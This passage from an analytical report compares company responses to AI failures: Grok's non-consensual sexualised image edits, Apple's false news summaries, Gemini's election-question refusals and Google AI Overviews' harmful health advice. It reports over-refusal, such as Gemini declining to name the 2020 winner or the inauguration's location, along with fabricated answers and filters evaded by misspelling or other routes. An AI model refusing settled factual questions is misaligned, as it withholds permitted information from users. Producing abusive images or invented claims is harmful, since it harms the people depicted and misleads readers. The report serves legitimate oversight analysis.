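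The strictest limits therefore applied to Grok's public account, where the pictures were mildest. Starting there made sense because a humiliating picture does more damage when it appears under the victim's own post. But someone who makes a far more explicit picture in private can send it to the victim's colleagues or classmates a minute later.

xAI would have done better to check every finished image with the same classifier, whichever route the request had taken. Spicy Mode made this harder, because xAI wanted to allow some nudity. Musk said Grok was meant to permit it for "imaginary adult humans", so a filter had to tell invented people from real ones. Refusing sexual edits to any uploaded photograph of a person would have avoided most of that difficulty, at the cost of refusing some adults who wanted to edit pictures of themselves.

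The fix also seems to have worked better for women than for men. According to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*, a male reporter found that Grok would still put him in bikinis and sexual poses on the app, on X and on the website, which didn't require an account. The reporter had consented, but Grok had no way to verify that he was the man in the photograph. X's rule covered all "real people", so at least on X this was a failure to enforce it.

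### Tests after the limits

Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes the most systematic test, in which nine Reuters reporters gave Grok prompts modelled on real abuse. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts, according to Malwarebytes. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had told Grok that the person was vulnerable or would be humiliated. Five days later, Grok produced such images for 29 of 43 prompts.

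That is a fall from 82 to 67 per cent, which could easily be chance with so few prompts. The reporters were also looking for failures, so the rates don't apply to ordinary requests. The comparison with competitors is more informative, because systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same prompts.

The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* (2026) likewise noted that rival tools with basic safeguards had been "far less visibly abused at scale". This is partly because those tools don't publish their pictures on a social network. That difference in visibility doesn't affect the Reuters test.

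By June 2026, WIRED had looked through hundreds of public links to Grok's website and found dozens of highly sexualised images and videos of famous women, including a member of Congress, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. The material disappeared soon after WIRED asked about it.

Researchers also told WIRED that the filters added since January seemed to have reduced images that undress real people, and users of deepfake forums were complaining about the tighter moderation. Those complaints are fairly good evidence that the filters had some effect. Canada's privacy commissioner, however, concluded that the companies had not "demonstrated the effectiveness of these safeguards". xAI could have settled the matter by publishing the results of repeated tests on every route.

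### Governments step in

Indonesia blocked Grok on Saturday 10 January, and Malaysia did so the next day. A government can't adjust a chatbot's filters, so it has to choose between leaving the product alone and blocking all of it, including its text answers. The blocks applied only to people in those two countries, so they couldn't stop users elsewhere from editing photographs of Indonesian and Malaysian women.

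The blocks put pressure on xAI, which announced its clothing rule four days after the first block. Britain, California, France, India and the European Commission were also pressing the company then, so it's hard to say whose pressure mattered most. Some governments lifted their bans after xAI added safety measures, according to the OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026).

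Investigations moved much more slowly. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened one into X on 12 January. On 3 February it determined that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), and in February and March it ran its own tests of Grok on X. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported that Ofcom narrowed the case in October to illegal content and the handling of complaints, after X had changed its systems to keep pornography from under-18s and users of unverified age. Ofcom had still not decided whether X broke the law.

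European Union law had a similar gap. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms such as X to assess and reduce the risks they create, but according to AI Forensics it didn't cover Grok's website and app. The companies therefore faced the most legal pressure over the part of the product they fixed first. That pressure may not be why they fixed it first, since the public account was also where everybody could see the images, but the law gave them little reason to hurry with the rest.

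Even on X, the risk reports that the Act requires had been of little use. None of the three that X had filed assessed Grok, according to Vergnolle (2026) in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. Vergnolle also cites internal documents indicating that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. A team that small would struggle to test every route and every kind of request, which may explain why the repairs were patchy.

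A new EU ban applies to AI systems themselves, so it no longer matters whether a picture is made on X or on a separate website. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent (Faisal, 2026, *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*). Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.

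Kitson (2026) reports in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that providers may not put an AI system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against such material. An app built only to undress people has to close, while a general chatbot can stay if it blocks these requests. This distinction is sensible because undressing apps have almost no legitimate use.

However, the definition is narrower than the problem of January 2026. Many of the images the CCDH counted showed people in bikinis or underwear, and such images don't necessarily show intimate parts or sexual activity. AI Forensics had warned in January that laws limited to sexually explicit content miss these images, as well as edits that remove a Muslim woman's hijab.

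On the afternoon the EU's ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect, nine of the ten most popular sites offering them were still online there, according to research for Green members of the European Parliament reported in NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten sites had drawn more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, including over six million from the EU. The ban's first day is too early to judge its effect, and the European Commission had already asked Apple, Google and Meta how they were keeping such tools from spreading.

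### Which failure called for a pause

Google acted within about two days of the outcry over pictures that mostly embarrassed the company. xAI introduced its first limit 12 days after the apology on Grok's account, and a rule about the content itself after 17 days. Meanwhile, strangers were sexualising photographs of real people. The Times estimated that the account was publishing an average of 200,000 sexualised images of women a day. If the daily number was roughly steady, stopping them on 3 January, when Musk issued his warning, would have prevented about a million.

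A pause would also have blocked less legitimate use at Grok than it did at Gemini. About half of the images in Bouchaud's sample showed people in minimal attire, so turning the feature off would have blocked roughly one other picture for each of those. Some of the other pictures were abusive too, such as one that put a teenager in an SS uniform. Few shutoffs block so few other outputs for each one they target. Microsoft's cap on Bing Chat mostly cut off harmless conversations, and Google's pause must have blocked many ordinary pictures of people. Grok users could also easily make legitimate edits, such as removing a stranger from a holiday photograph, with other software.

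Recurrence is harder to compare. Gemini couldn't generate another inaccurate image of a pope while the feature was off, and Google has published no error rate for the version that replaced it. Grok's failure became rarer on the public account but kept recurring through other routes, with men as well as women, and on the website five months later.

xAI should have stopped all editing of photographs of people, on X, the website and the app, in the first days of January. It could then have reopened each route once the clothing rule had passed tests there, with men's pictures as well as women's. That might have taken a few weeks, and people who wanted to edit their own photographs would have lost very little in the meantime.

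## News and elections: Apple's paused summaries and Gemini's refusals

In January 2025 Apple stopped summarising alerts from news and entertainment apps because some summaries reported things that hadn't happened. Google had been blocking election questions in Gemini since the previous spring, mostly as a precaution. Both were domain-wide shutoffs, one covering a group of apps and the other a subject. Apple restored its summaries in the next major version of its software, but Gemini still refused basic political questions in March 2025, fifteen months after Google first announced the restriction.

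### Several headlines in one line

Notification summaries are part of Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features. When several alerts from one app pile up, the feature summarizes them in a single sentence, according to Tom's Guide's *Apple Intelligence will summarize news again in iOS 26*. The language model that writes the sentence runs on the device, so the model has to be small. Willison (2024) understood it to have about 3 billion parameters. The largest chatbots run on far bigger models in data centres.

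Headlines are hard to shorten safely because an editor has already cut almost everything that can go. Willison noted that the model shortened a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister to "Netanyahu arrested", which had not happened. A similar error in a summary of a family group chat would do little harm, since the reader knows the people and would probably notice, but someone reading a news alert doesn't know the story yet.

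The dispute began in December 2024, when the feature summarised a BBC alert as "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, then facing charges over the killing of an insurance executive, had not shot himself. In January, users of the BBC Sport app read that "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal, comes out as gay", according to ChannelNews' *Apple's Controversial AI-Powered News Summaries Suspended*. Nadal is Spanish, and the story was about another player.

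### Labels first, then removal

The BBC complained in December. Apple didn't respond until January, when it promised an update to clarify which text came from AI, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. Apple also pointed out that the feature was still in beta, or public testing, according to iDownloadBlog's *Apple has temporarily disabled notification summaries for news and entertainment*.

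Labeling the summaries addressed only part of the BBC's complaint. The false summaries seemed to come from the BBC, which objected that they damaged trust in its journalism and in news generally. Clearer labels would shift the blame to Apple. But someone who reads "Netanyahu arrested" in italics is still misinformed, because true and false summaries carry the same label. Readers can check a summary only by opening the original alerts, which it was supposed to save them from doing.

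Reporters Without Borders, a press-freedom group, wanted Apple to remove the feature. Vincent Berthier, the group's technology head, said that "facts can't be decided by a roll of the dice".

On 16 January 2025 Apple released a test version of iOS 18.3, the iPhone's operating system, that turned off notification summaries for every app in the News & Entertainment category. *Apple Pausing AI Notification Summaries for News* (Brome, 2025) reports that summaries for other apps stayed on, now in italics and with a clearer beta notice, and that users could more easily turn them off for individual apps. In a statement to Silicon Republic (2025), Apple called the pause temporary and promised improvements in "a future software update". It gave no date and no standard that the improved summaries would have to meet.

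Users lost almost nothing from this shutoff because they got the original headlines instead, which were more accurate and only slightly longer. The summaries had also been optional and worked only on the latest iPhones.

The rule was also easy to enforce, because a phone can apply it by checking which app sent an alert, without interpreting the text. Rewording a headline couldn't get around it. The category didn't match the problem perfectly, since it presumably covered harmless alerts about new television episodes but not headlines that a friend forwarded in a message. Still, Apple could state exactly what it had switched off, and any user could check.

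### The return in iOS 26

In July 2025, six months after the pause, Apple restored news summaries in the fourth developer beta of iOS 26. The finished version also included them, according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new*.

AppleInsider reported that users now had to choose which categories to summarise, and that only News & Entertainment had a warning. The warning, in red, read "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information." 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps* also describes an option to report bad summaries. Each news summary carried the line "Summarized by Apple Intelligence". According to MacDailyNews' *Apple reintroduces Apple Intelligence Notification Summaries for News apps* (2025), Apple said it had improved the summaries and would keep refining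 them during the beta.

Most of these changes concern labelling and consent, and only the last could make a summary more accurate. Apple gave no error rate for either version, so outsiders can't tell how much the model improved. heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* showed a new example of a strange summary from the beta and asked whether such summaries were merely funny or also dangerous. Examples from a beta don't show how common errors were after the release.

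Asking users to opt in was still a reasonable way to bring the feature back. Anyone who turned it on had seen a blunt warning and could tap through to the original alerts. The BBC and other publishers had no such choice, although the summaries appeared under their names.

### Google's precaution

Chatbots already had a poor record on election questions by the time Google acted. Two research groups, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, had found mistakes in a third of the answers that Microsoft's chatbot gave about Swiss and German elections in 2023. *Don't Bother Asking AI About the EU Elections* (Marinov, 2024) reports that the groups told Microsoft, repeated the first test a month later and got the same error rate.

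Google first announced limits on election questions in December 2023, and in February 2024 it announced similar limits for the European Parliament elections. In March it described the restriction in a post about India's general election and confirmed a worldwide rollout, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. TechCrunch noted that days earlier India had told companies to get government permission before launching new AI models. Regulation may therefore have affected the timing, though Google cited "an abundance of caution". Google told Marinov that all language models had known limitations and that Google Search was the better source for election information.

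Gemini answered blocked questions with a preset message suggesting Google Search. It gave that reply to "who is Donald Trump" and, in a Tech Monitor test, to "how do I register to vote in the UK". In *Google's and Microsoft's AI Chatbots Refuse to Say Who Won*, written for WIRED, Gilbert (2024) found that in June 2024 neither Gemini nor Microsoft's Copilot, the successor to Bing Chat, would say who had won the 2020 American election or any other election. After a gunman tried to kill Trump that summer, Gemini refused to discuss the attack because of its election policy, according to Fox Business' *Google AI chatbot refuses to answer questions about Trump assassination attempt*.

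The refusals continued after the election. In January 2025 Gemini wouldn't give the time or place of Trump's inauguration, while ChatGPT and Grok would, according to NewsBusters' *Google AI Undermines Trump’s Inauguration in Latest Act of Defiance* (2025). The test comes from a conservative campaign group, but it fits TechCrunch's findings two months later. TechCrunch found that Claude, Meta AI and ChatGPT answered political questions that Gemini refused. Gemini sometimes named the current president and vice-president correctly and sometimes declined to answer, according to a copy of the TechCrunch article on All Global News.

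Many of these refusals were false positives, since the place of an inauguration is public record. Refusing to name the winner of the 2020 election was worse than unhelpful, because Trump has always disputed the result and a refusal can make a settled question look open.

Gemini's rivals, though, made the kind of errors Google was worried about. Marinov put twelve questions to three chatbots in German, English and Russian. Gemini refused every political question except one asking whether China is democratic. When asked in Russian for the German parties' lead candidates, Copilot named five politicians, none of whom was leading a party's campaign. ChatGPT recommended five Telegram channels for election news in Russian, all of which it had invented.

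### Deciding what counts as an election question

Google had to judge from a user's wording whether a question was about an election. The early version of this check was easy to get around, and TechCrunch found that Gemini still answered some election questions when they were misspelt.

How often Gemini answered election prompts also varied by country. *Who Would Chatbots Vote For?* (2024), a study of the 2024 European elections, tested Gemini with 24 prompts for each country. Gemini answered 17 for Cyprus, 13 for the Netherlands and one for Poland. Across the 20 countries listed, it answered 29 per cent. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, found that it answered only 2 per cent of election prompts. The two studies used different prompts, so both figures could be right.

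Copilot's block was less consistent, and the protection it gave voters varied with the language they used. Stanusch and colleagues wrote 100 questions about the European and American elections, translated them into nine other languages and submitted each one twice. Copilot blocked 93 per cent of the European questions in English but only 23 per cent in Greek. For the American election, it blocked 96 per cent in English and 20 per cent in German.

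Three months later, the researchers repeated 50 of the European questions by hand in four languages. The block had become more consistent only because it had weakened to roughly 30 per cent everywhere. Microsoft had changed it with little explanation, and the researchers noticed by chance.

Google has the same problem in search, where it aims not to show AI Overviews for hard news and so must first decide what counts as hard news. Apple avoided this problem by turning off summaries based on the sender.

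### Wrong answers and withheld ones

AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* is the most useful audit here because it covers both refusals and errors. The group collected 598,717 answers to 817 prompts about three German state elections in September 2024. It could test the Copilot chatbot directly, but it had to test Google's and OpenAI's models through the API, which lets other software use a model.

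| System | Questions blocked | Inaccurate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot chatbot | About 35 per cent in August, later about 80 per cent | About 5 to 10 per cent of those it gave |
| Gemini | Nearly all in the chatbot | 45 per cent, later 60 per cent, through the API |
| GPT-4o | Not measured in the chatbot | About 14 per cent through the API |
| GPT-3.5 | Not measured in the chatbot | About 30 per cent through the API |

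If Gemini's chatbot would have been as inaccurate as the API, these figures imply that for every 100 questions, the block prevented roughly 45 to 60 wrong answers and withheld 40 to 55 right ones. That is a good trade when a wrong answer might give someone the wrong election date and a search engine is one click away. However, the chatbot may have made fewer errors than the API, because a chatbot can have extra instructions and other settings.

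Copilot's block is much harder to defend on the same reasoning. If Copilot would have answered the blocked questions incorrectly as often as the ones it did answer, blocking 80 out of 100 prevented between four and eight wrong answers and withheld more than 70 right ones.

Copilot also blocked the wrong questions, refusing about 80 per cent of those on voting procedures but sometimes only 2 per cent of those about parties or candidates. AlgorithmWatch found models inventing scandals about politicians, which can do them lasting damage. Questions about procedures can also matter a great deal to voters, but voters can usually find the answers on an official website.

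Microsoft strengthened the block after AlgorithmWatch reported its August findings, while Google and OpenAI made no visible changes. Google's block covered only its own chatbot, so businesses could still build election tools on a model that got about half its answers wrong.

Stanusch and colleagues prefer Gemini's strict block on election questions to ChatGPT's almost complete lack of one, at least until companies find other effective safeguards. That seems right for 2024 questions about candidates, polls and current deadlines, but it doesn't justify refusing to name past winners or serving presidents. Google could have answered those questions from a short, checked list.

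### A restriction without an end

Google easily ended a different election measure. It paused American election advertisements when the polls closed on 5 November 2024 and lifted the pause on 11 November, according to its *Update to Political Content policy (November 2024)* (2024). The pause concerned a single vote, so the company could tell when it was no longer needed.

Gemini's restriction covered elections worldwide, and because one is always coming up somewhere, it had no natural end date. Google hadn't said what error rate would be low enough to lift the restriction, or when it would review it. If Google did lift it, someone at the company would have to answer for the first serious mistake.

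Apple also stated no test for ending its pause, but the pause was more likely to end because the company had publicly promised an update, releases a major version of iOS every year, and had advertised the missing feature. Google had less to gain from answering political questions. Its incentive to answer them grew somewhat after Trump's victory, when advisers including Marc Andreessen and David Sacks accused AI companies of censorship and competitors became more willing to answer.

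A better restriction would have had a review date after each major election and a fixed set of questions for testing the model. Google could then have allowed questions about settled facts first, voting procedures once the model's answers matched official sources, and candidates last.

Google never announced a clear date for lifting the restriction, but it had changed course by September 2026. Richardson (2026) wrote in *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* that the Gemini app and Google's AI search features would connect people with polling places, registration deadlines and live results. The data came from state and local governments, the Associated Press and Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles voting information.

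### The 2026 midterms

OpenAI also put Democracy Works' data into ChatGPT, according to its *Election information and safeguards in 2026*. Tech Policy Press reported that Anthropic used banners that sent Claude's users to the nonprofit's website and warned that the chatbot's information could be out of date. Supplying official data is a better targeted fix than a warning because it can correct the answer itself.

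Chatbots' error rates on election questions differ widely between studies. States United's *AI and Elections* reports factual errors in 6.9 per cent of Google's AI answers and 8.2 per cent of ChatGPT's answers to routine voter questions in autumn 2025, but none in January and February 2026. A study by Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36 per cent of election answers from Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

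States United's second round covered only three states and a fixed list of common questions, so its count of zero errors doesn't mean that chatbots had stopped making mistakes. It also counted incomplete answers separately, and ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9 per cent of its answers about races for governor. In September, *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported a study that found nearly a third of chatbots' voting answers incomplete or outdated.

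Official data doesn't help when users ask whom to support. Gemini and three rivals recommended candidates before Brazil's 2026 elections, in breach of electoral law, according to a study by the campaign group Ekō covered in the OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Election Misinformation and Recommend Candidates in Brazil* (2026). McQue (2026) reported for NPR, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, that American chatbots also recommended candidates. A narrow refusal makes sense here, since a chatbot can compare the candidates' policies without choosing one for the voter.

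Google's search products also continued to withhold election answers at times. States United found that, from about 2 February 2026, many election searches returned only a list of links instead of a written summary. Spot checks suggested that other subjects kept their summaries. Google removed the election summaries at about the time States United stopped finding errors in them. The summaries had mentioned a state's official election website 55.6 per cent of the time, while the new format never mentioned one.

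On 27 October 2026, a week before the midterms, someone posted a screenshot of AI Mode, the chatbot in Google Search, declining to say who had won the 2020 presidential election. It named Trump as the winner in 2016 and 2024. *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will* (Katz, 2026) found that the Gemini app, which had refused the same question two years earlier, now answered that Joe Biden had won by 306 electoral votes to 232.

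Google blamed a "technical gap". Its systems check election answers against news reports or Associated Press data for recent races and against historical records for older ones, but this check failed for 2020 and for the 2022 Senate races (Bickerton, 2026, *Google responds to its AI refusing to say who won 2020 election*). AI Mode was naming Biden as the 2020 winner again by Wednesday evening, about 19 hours after the first screenshots.

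Molloy (2026), in *Why Wouldn't Google's AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?*, guessed that AI Mode refused by default whenever it couldn't complete the check. That would explain most of what users saw, but not why people connecting through other countries got a direct answer. Refusing is a sensible default for questions about next week's polling hours, which may have changed since the model was trained. But the 2020 result can't change, so Google could store it and let AI Mode give it even when the check fails.

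## Google's AI Overviews: strange answers in 2024, liver tests in 2026

Google gave AI Overviews to all its American users in May 2024. Within days, the summaries had recommended eating rocks and putting glue on pizza. Google kept the feature running but changed how it chose which searches got Overviews and which sources they used. In January 2026, it removed the summaries for two questions about liver tests. Both responses were targeted fixes, but the second was much narrower, because the 2024 changes were aimed at whole classes of strange searches.

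### From a search to a summary

Google first decides whether to show an Overview for a search. According to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), it shows one when its systems predict that the Overview will add something to the ordinary results and confidence in the answer is high. To find web pages for the summary, Google runs several related searches on subtopics at once, a technique called query fan-out (Rijo, *Explaining AI Overviews*, 2026). A customised Gemini model then writes the summary from the results, and Google attaches links to supporting pages.

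Someone who asks about liver blood tests might therefore get a summary that draws on searches about particular enzymes or liver diseases. These searches can broaden the answer, and the linked pages can differ a good deal from the top ordinary results, which Google has spent decades learning to rank.

Google also seems to check some summaries after the model has written them. For *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025), Hu, Baumann and colleagues submitted 1,508 questions about baby care and pregnancy in April 2025. Google showed an Overview for 1,272 of them. The code of another 157 results pages contained Overviews that Google had generated and then hidden. About 16 per cent of the hidden summaries had little to do with the question, compared with 1 per cent of the visible ones. The hidden summaries also often contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination material.

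In this test, Google withheld about one in nine of the Overviews it had written. Checking an Overview after it is written can be more precise than blocking a search phrase, because the check can take the answer into account. But it only helps with faults it can recognise, and a summary that leaves out something important may look fine.

### Rocks and glue

On 30 May 2024 Google published an explanation of the strange answers. Practically nobody had searched for "How many rocks should I eat?" before screenshots of the answer spread, and few websites discuss the question seriously, a gap that Google calls a data void. One of the few pages that addressed it was satire, which a provider of geological software had republished on its website. The Overview linked to that page and repeated the joke as advice. According to *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back* (Roytburg, 2024), a reporter who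 tried a similar search got a summary saying that rocks contain minerals that are important for the body.

An Overview suggested mixing about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into pizza sauce to keep the cheese on, advice that came from an old forum post. Google pointed out that forums are often a good source of first-hand information, which is particularly true for cooking, but the model failed to distinguish a troll's post from real cooking advice.

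In both cases the summary closely followed its source, which was meant as a joke. Google used this to argue that Overviews generally don't "hallucinate", or make things up, as chatbots do. It blamed errors on misread searches, misread language on web pages, and a lack of good pages. If that diagnosis is right, changing which searches trigger an Overview and which sources it draws on would help more than retraining the model.

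Google also said that some screenshots were faked, and that widely shared Overviews about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant and depression had never appeared. Outsiders had no good way to check this afterwards, because a search that returns no bad answer today may have returned one last week.

### What Google changed

Google said it had made more than a dozen technical improvements. It wrote that it looks for changes that also help with searches it hasn't seen yet, and doesn't simply "fix" queries one by one. The post describes the improvements briefly and gives no test results for them.

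Google improved its detection of nonsensical searches so that they wouldn't get an Overview. This restriction does little harm, because a user whose sincere question is mistaken for a silly one still gets the ordinary results. Google also limited the use of satire and humour as sources. That is harder to do well, since the rock article was on the website of a real company in a relevant industry.

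Google limited user-written content in answers that could give misleading advice, but it didn't ban forums. Such content was still a major source two years later. Testers for Common Sense Media's *Google Search*, a safety assessment from summer 2026, audited more than 2,100 citations in Overviews and AI Mode. Facebook, Reddit, YouTube and other user-generated platforms accounted for 29 per cent of them. There is no comparable figure from before May 2024, so the audit can't show whether the limit reduced that share.

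Google limited when Overviews appear for searches where they "were not proving to be as helpful", but didn't name those searches. For health, it said it already had strong guardrails and had launched "additional triggering refinements". Nobody outside the company could tell from these statements whether Google had stopped showing Overviews for any medical questions, or for which ones.

In June, The Verge found that a search for how much glue to add to pizza again produced the advice to add glue, this time with a link to a Business Insider article about the fiasco. A limit on forum jokes doesn't exclude news stories that quote them. When Roytburg's colleagues at Fortune then tried various searches about pizza, cheese and glue, they got no Overview, so Google may have blocked the whole subject. A broad block was clearly fine here, since people don't need summaries about putting glue on pizza.

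### One violation in 7 million

In the same post, Google reported fewer than one content policy violation per 7 million unique queries with an Overview. It counted content as a violation if it was potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise against its rules. This figure is not an error rate, because an Overview can be wrong without breaking a content policy. Google didn't say whether it had counted the answers about rocks or glue as violations.

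Counting unique queries also doesn't show how many people saw a bad answer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Overviews appeared on 700 million different queries. Google's rate would allow up to 100 violations. If all 100 were rare searches, perhaps a few hundred people saw them. If one was a common question about a medicine, hundreds of thousands of people could have seen a bad answer, and the rate would be the same.

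The figure includes only the violations that Google found. The company said it monitored feedback and outside reports, but didn't say how many Overviews anyone had reviewed or over what period. Someone who reads a plausible but wrong range for a blood test has no reason to report it. Menczer (2026) argues in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that, more generally, when AI health advice harms someone, no record exists outside the platform and independent researchers can't measure the consequences.

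Google also said in the post that its tests had found Overviews about as accurate as featured snippets, the excerpts from a single web page that it displays prominently in search results. Hu and colleagues later compared the two on 322 results pages that showed both, and found them inconsistent on 32 per cent. Direct contradictions were rare, at 1.8 per cent. More often the two gave different numbers (18.7 per cent) or differed in some other important way, such as how serious they said a risk was. This suggests that matching featured snippets is a fairly low standard, though it doesn't refute Google's claim, since two equally accurate features can still disagree.

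### How often Overviews appeared

The best-known count from 2024 comes from BrightEdge, a company that sells search-marketing software. Goodwin's *Google AI Overviews visibility drops, only shows for 15% of queries* reports that BrightEdge's data showed Overviews on less than 15 per cent of searches, down from 84 per cent. The 84 per cent dates from when the feature was an optional experiment. TechRadar's *Is your search getting better?* reports that the decline began in April, before the launch, and that the share fell from 11 to 7 per cent during June. The rocks and glue answers therefore explain at most a fall from about 15 to 7 per cent, and some of that would probably have happened anyway. Google disputed the numbers, telling Fortune that BrightEdge's searches weren't representative and probably included those of people who had opted out.

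Google cut AI Overviews much less for health than for other subjects. BrightEdge found them on 76 per cent of health searches in January 2024 and 63 per cent in May. Over the same months, their share fell from 36 per cent to under 1 per cent for restaurant searches, and from 30 per cent to under 1 per cent for travel. There is some logic to this, because health questions often need several pages to answer and people searching for restaurants mostly need a map, but it left the feature concentrated where errors do the most damage.

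In March 2025 Google announced that it would extend Overviews to "thousands more health topics", according to BGR's *AI Overviews Will Show Even More Health Info In Google Search*. BrightEdge's *Healthcare and AI Overviews* shows the share of health searches with Overviews rising from 59 to 89 per cent, measured on the same date in three successive Decembers. But a study by the marketing firm WebFX, covered in Stacker's *AI overviews in healthcare* (2026), found them on only about half of health searches, while *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) found them on nearly all the health questions it tested.

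| Count | Date | Searches | Share with an Overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrightEdge | December 2023 | Health keywords | 59 per cent |
| BrightEdge, in Goodwin | January 2024 | Health searches | 76 per cent |
| BrightEdge, in Goodwin | May 2024 | Health searches | 63 per cent |
| BrightEdge | December 2024 | Health keywords | 84 per cent |
| Hu and colleagues | April 2025 | 1,508 questions on baby care and pregnancy | 84 per cent |
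| BrightEdge | December 2025 | Health keywords | 89 per cent |
| WebFX, in Stacker | Published March 2026 | More than 130,000 health searches | 51 per cent |
| Agnoli and colleagues | September 2026 | 3,611 health questions | 96.4 per cent |

The kind of search explains some of the spread. WebFX found Overviews on 73.9 per cent of searches with seven or more words, and half of the questions that Agnoli and colleagues used had at least 31 words. BrightEdge probably used different lists of searches in December 2023 and January 2024, because its figures for the two months are too far apart to be one trend. If the true starting point was 59 per cent, health coverage may not have fallen after the incident. But by 2026, Google was summarising at least half of the health searches in all of these samples.

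BrightEdge also found that Google showed no Overviews in any of the three years for some subjects, including suicide, self-harm, addiction, and the terms anorexia and bulimia. For searches such as "dermatologist near me", the share with Overviews fell from 100 per cent to zero. Google could therefore already switch off Overviews for parts of medicine, and had chosen to do so.

### Liver tests and pancreatic cancer

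The Guardian published its investigation of health Overviews at the start of January 2026. One summary advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid fatty food. Specialists said that doctors normally recommend the opposite and that following the summary could make patients more likely to die, according to Health Tech World's *Google’s AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026). Another summary gave normal ranges for liver blood tests without accounting for the patient's age, sex or ethnicity.

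British charities had recorded both faults well before that. In March 2025, 70 health organisations attended a meeting about Google's summaries, and in May they compiled a report, the Patient Information Forum's *Google AI Search results & the Health Sector*. It explains why the diet advice is dangerous. To keep their weight up, many people with pancreatic cancer need the fatty food that the Overview warned against, and those who lose too much weight may not be able to have treatment.

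The liver summary was wrong in a less obvious way. According to the British Liver Trust's entry in the report, the summary's ranges were accurate only for adult men. Three of its sources were American and one was Indian, and the trust warned that results could differ from normal British values by up to a factor of ten. Even a correct range would have needed an explanation, because some people with serious liver disease have normal results and might skip a follow-up appointment, while a fifth of those with results outside the range have a healthy liver and might worry for nothing.

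The report lists other errors that are harder to blame on bad sources. An Overview claimed that The Lullaby Trust, a charity for safer infant sleep, had worked with the company Purflo on a baby bed. The charity had never done so and couldn't find the claim anywhere online. If the charity searched thoroughly, the model made the claim up, which Google had said Overviews generally don't do.

The MS Society found an Overview that treated two separate diagnoses of multiple sclerosis as successive stages of the disease. The charity itself fixed the answer by publishing a web page on that exact question, which the Overview then used. This targeted fix addressed the cause of the error, a gap in the sources. But the charity had noticed the error by chance, and charities can't write a page for every question that Google might get wrong.

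### Two phrases removed

On Sunday 11 January the Guardian reported that Google had removed the AI Overviews for two searches. Both asked what range is normal, one for "liver blood tests" and the other for "liver function tests". Gizmodo tried both searches on Tuesday morning and got short excerpts from ordinary search results instead (*Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews*, 2026).

The block was narrow. Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) reports that "lft reference range", which uses the common abbreviation for liver function tests, still produced a summary. Someone holding a lab report might well search for that, because the report may use the abbreviation. The criticised summaries about cancer and mental health also stayed up, according to the Guardian's story in the Irish Examiner. Google therefore did less about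 the pancreatic-cancer advice than about the liver ranges, although the cancer advice was probably more dangerous.

Later reports differ on whether reworded liver searches still produced AI Overviews. Gülen (2026), in *Google removes AI Overviews for some health queries*, reported that they had stopped doing so within hours. But on 29 January the British Liver Trust (2026) still warned that people who asked the question differently might get a misleading Overview. Google may have widened the block after the first story. Results may also vary between identical searches. When Common Sense Media repeated identical history searches in 2026, the answers differed in important ways 43 per cent of the time. A single search without an Overview therefore doesn't prove that Google has removed it, and a convincing check has to try many wordings many times.

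Google also still offered to send the same questions to AI Mode. The company had written in March 2025 that AI Mode would answer "far more queries" than Overviews, and more complex ones. In May 2026 it added a box leading straight to AI Mode at the bottom of every Overview. As with Grok's image tools, blocking one route does little if people can ask the same thing through another.

The removals seem inconsistent with Google's statement in 2024 that it doesn't simply fix queries one by one. A spokesperson said that the company doesn't comment on individual removals but works on "broad improvements" when Overviews miss context, according to Thurrott's *Google Turns Off Some AI Overviews Following Reports of “Dangerous” Medical Information*. Google may have been working on a broad improvement for lab tests, but it never described one, so outsiders can be sure only that it removed Overviews for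 the two phrases.

### Google's clinicians and the charities

Google told Gizmodo that its own clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate", and that high-quality websites supported it. Google didn't publish the review or say which instances it meant.

Google and the charities could both be right about the liver tests. Each number in the summary may have matched a reputable page, but the summary could still mislead a woman in Britain who compared it with her own result. A reviewer who checks statements against sources will pass an answer like that. The British Liver Trust objected mainly to what the summary left out, and it was surely right that patients need to know a normal result doesn't rule out liver disease.

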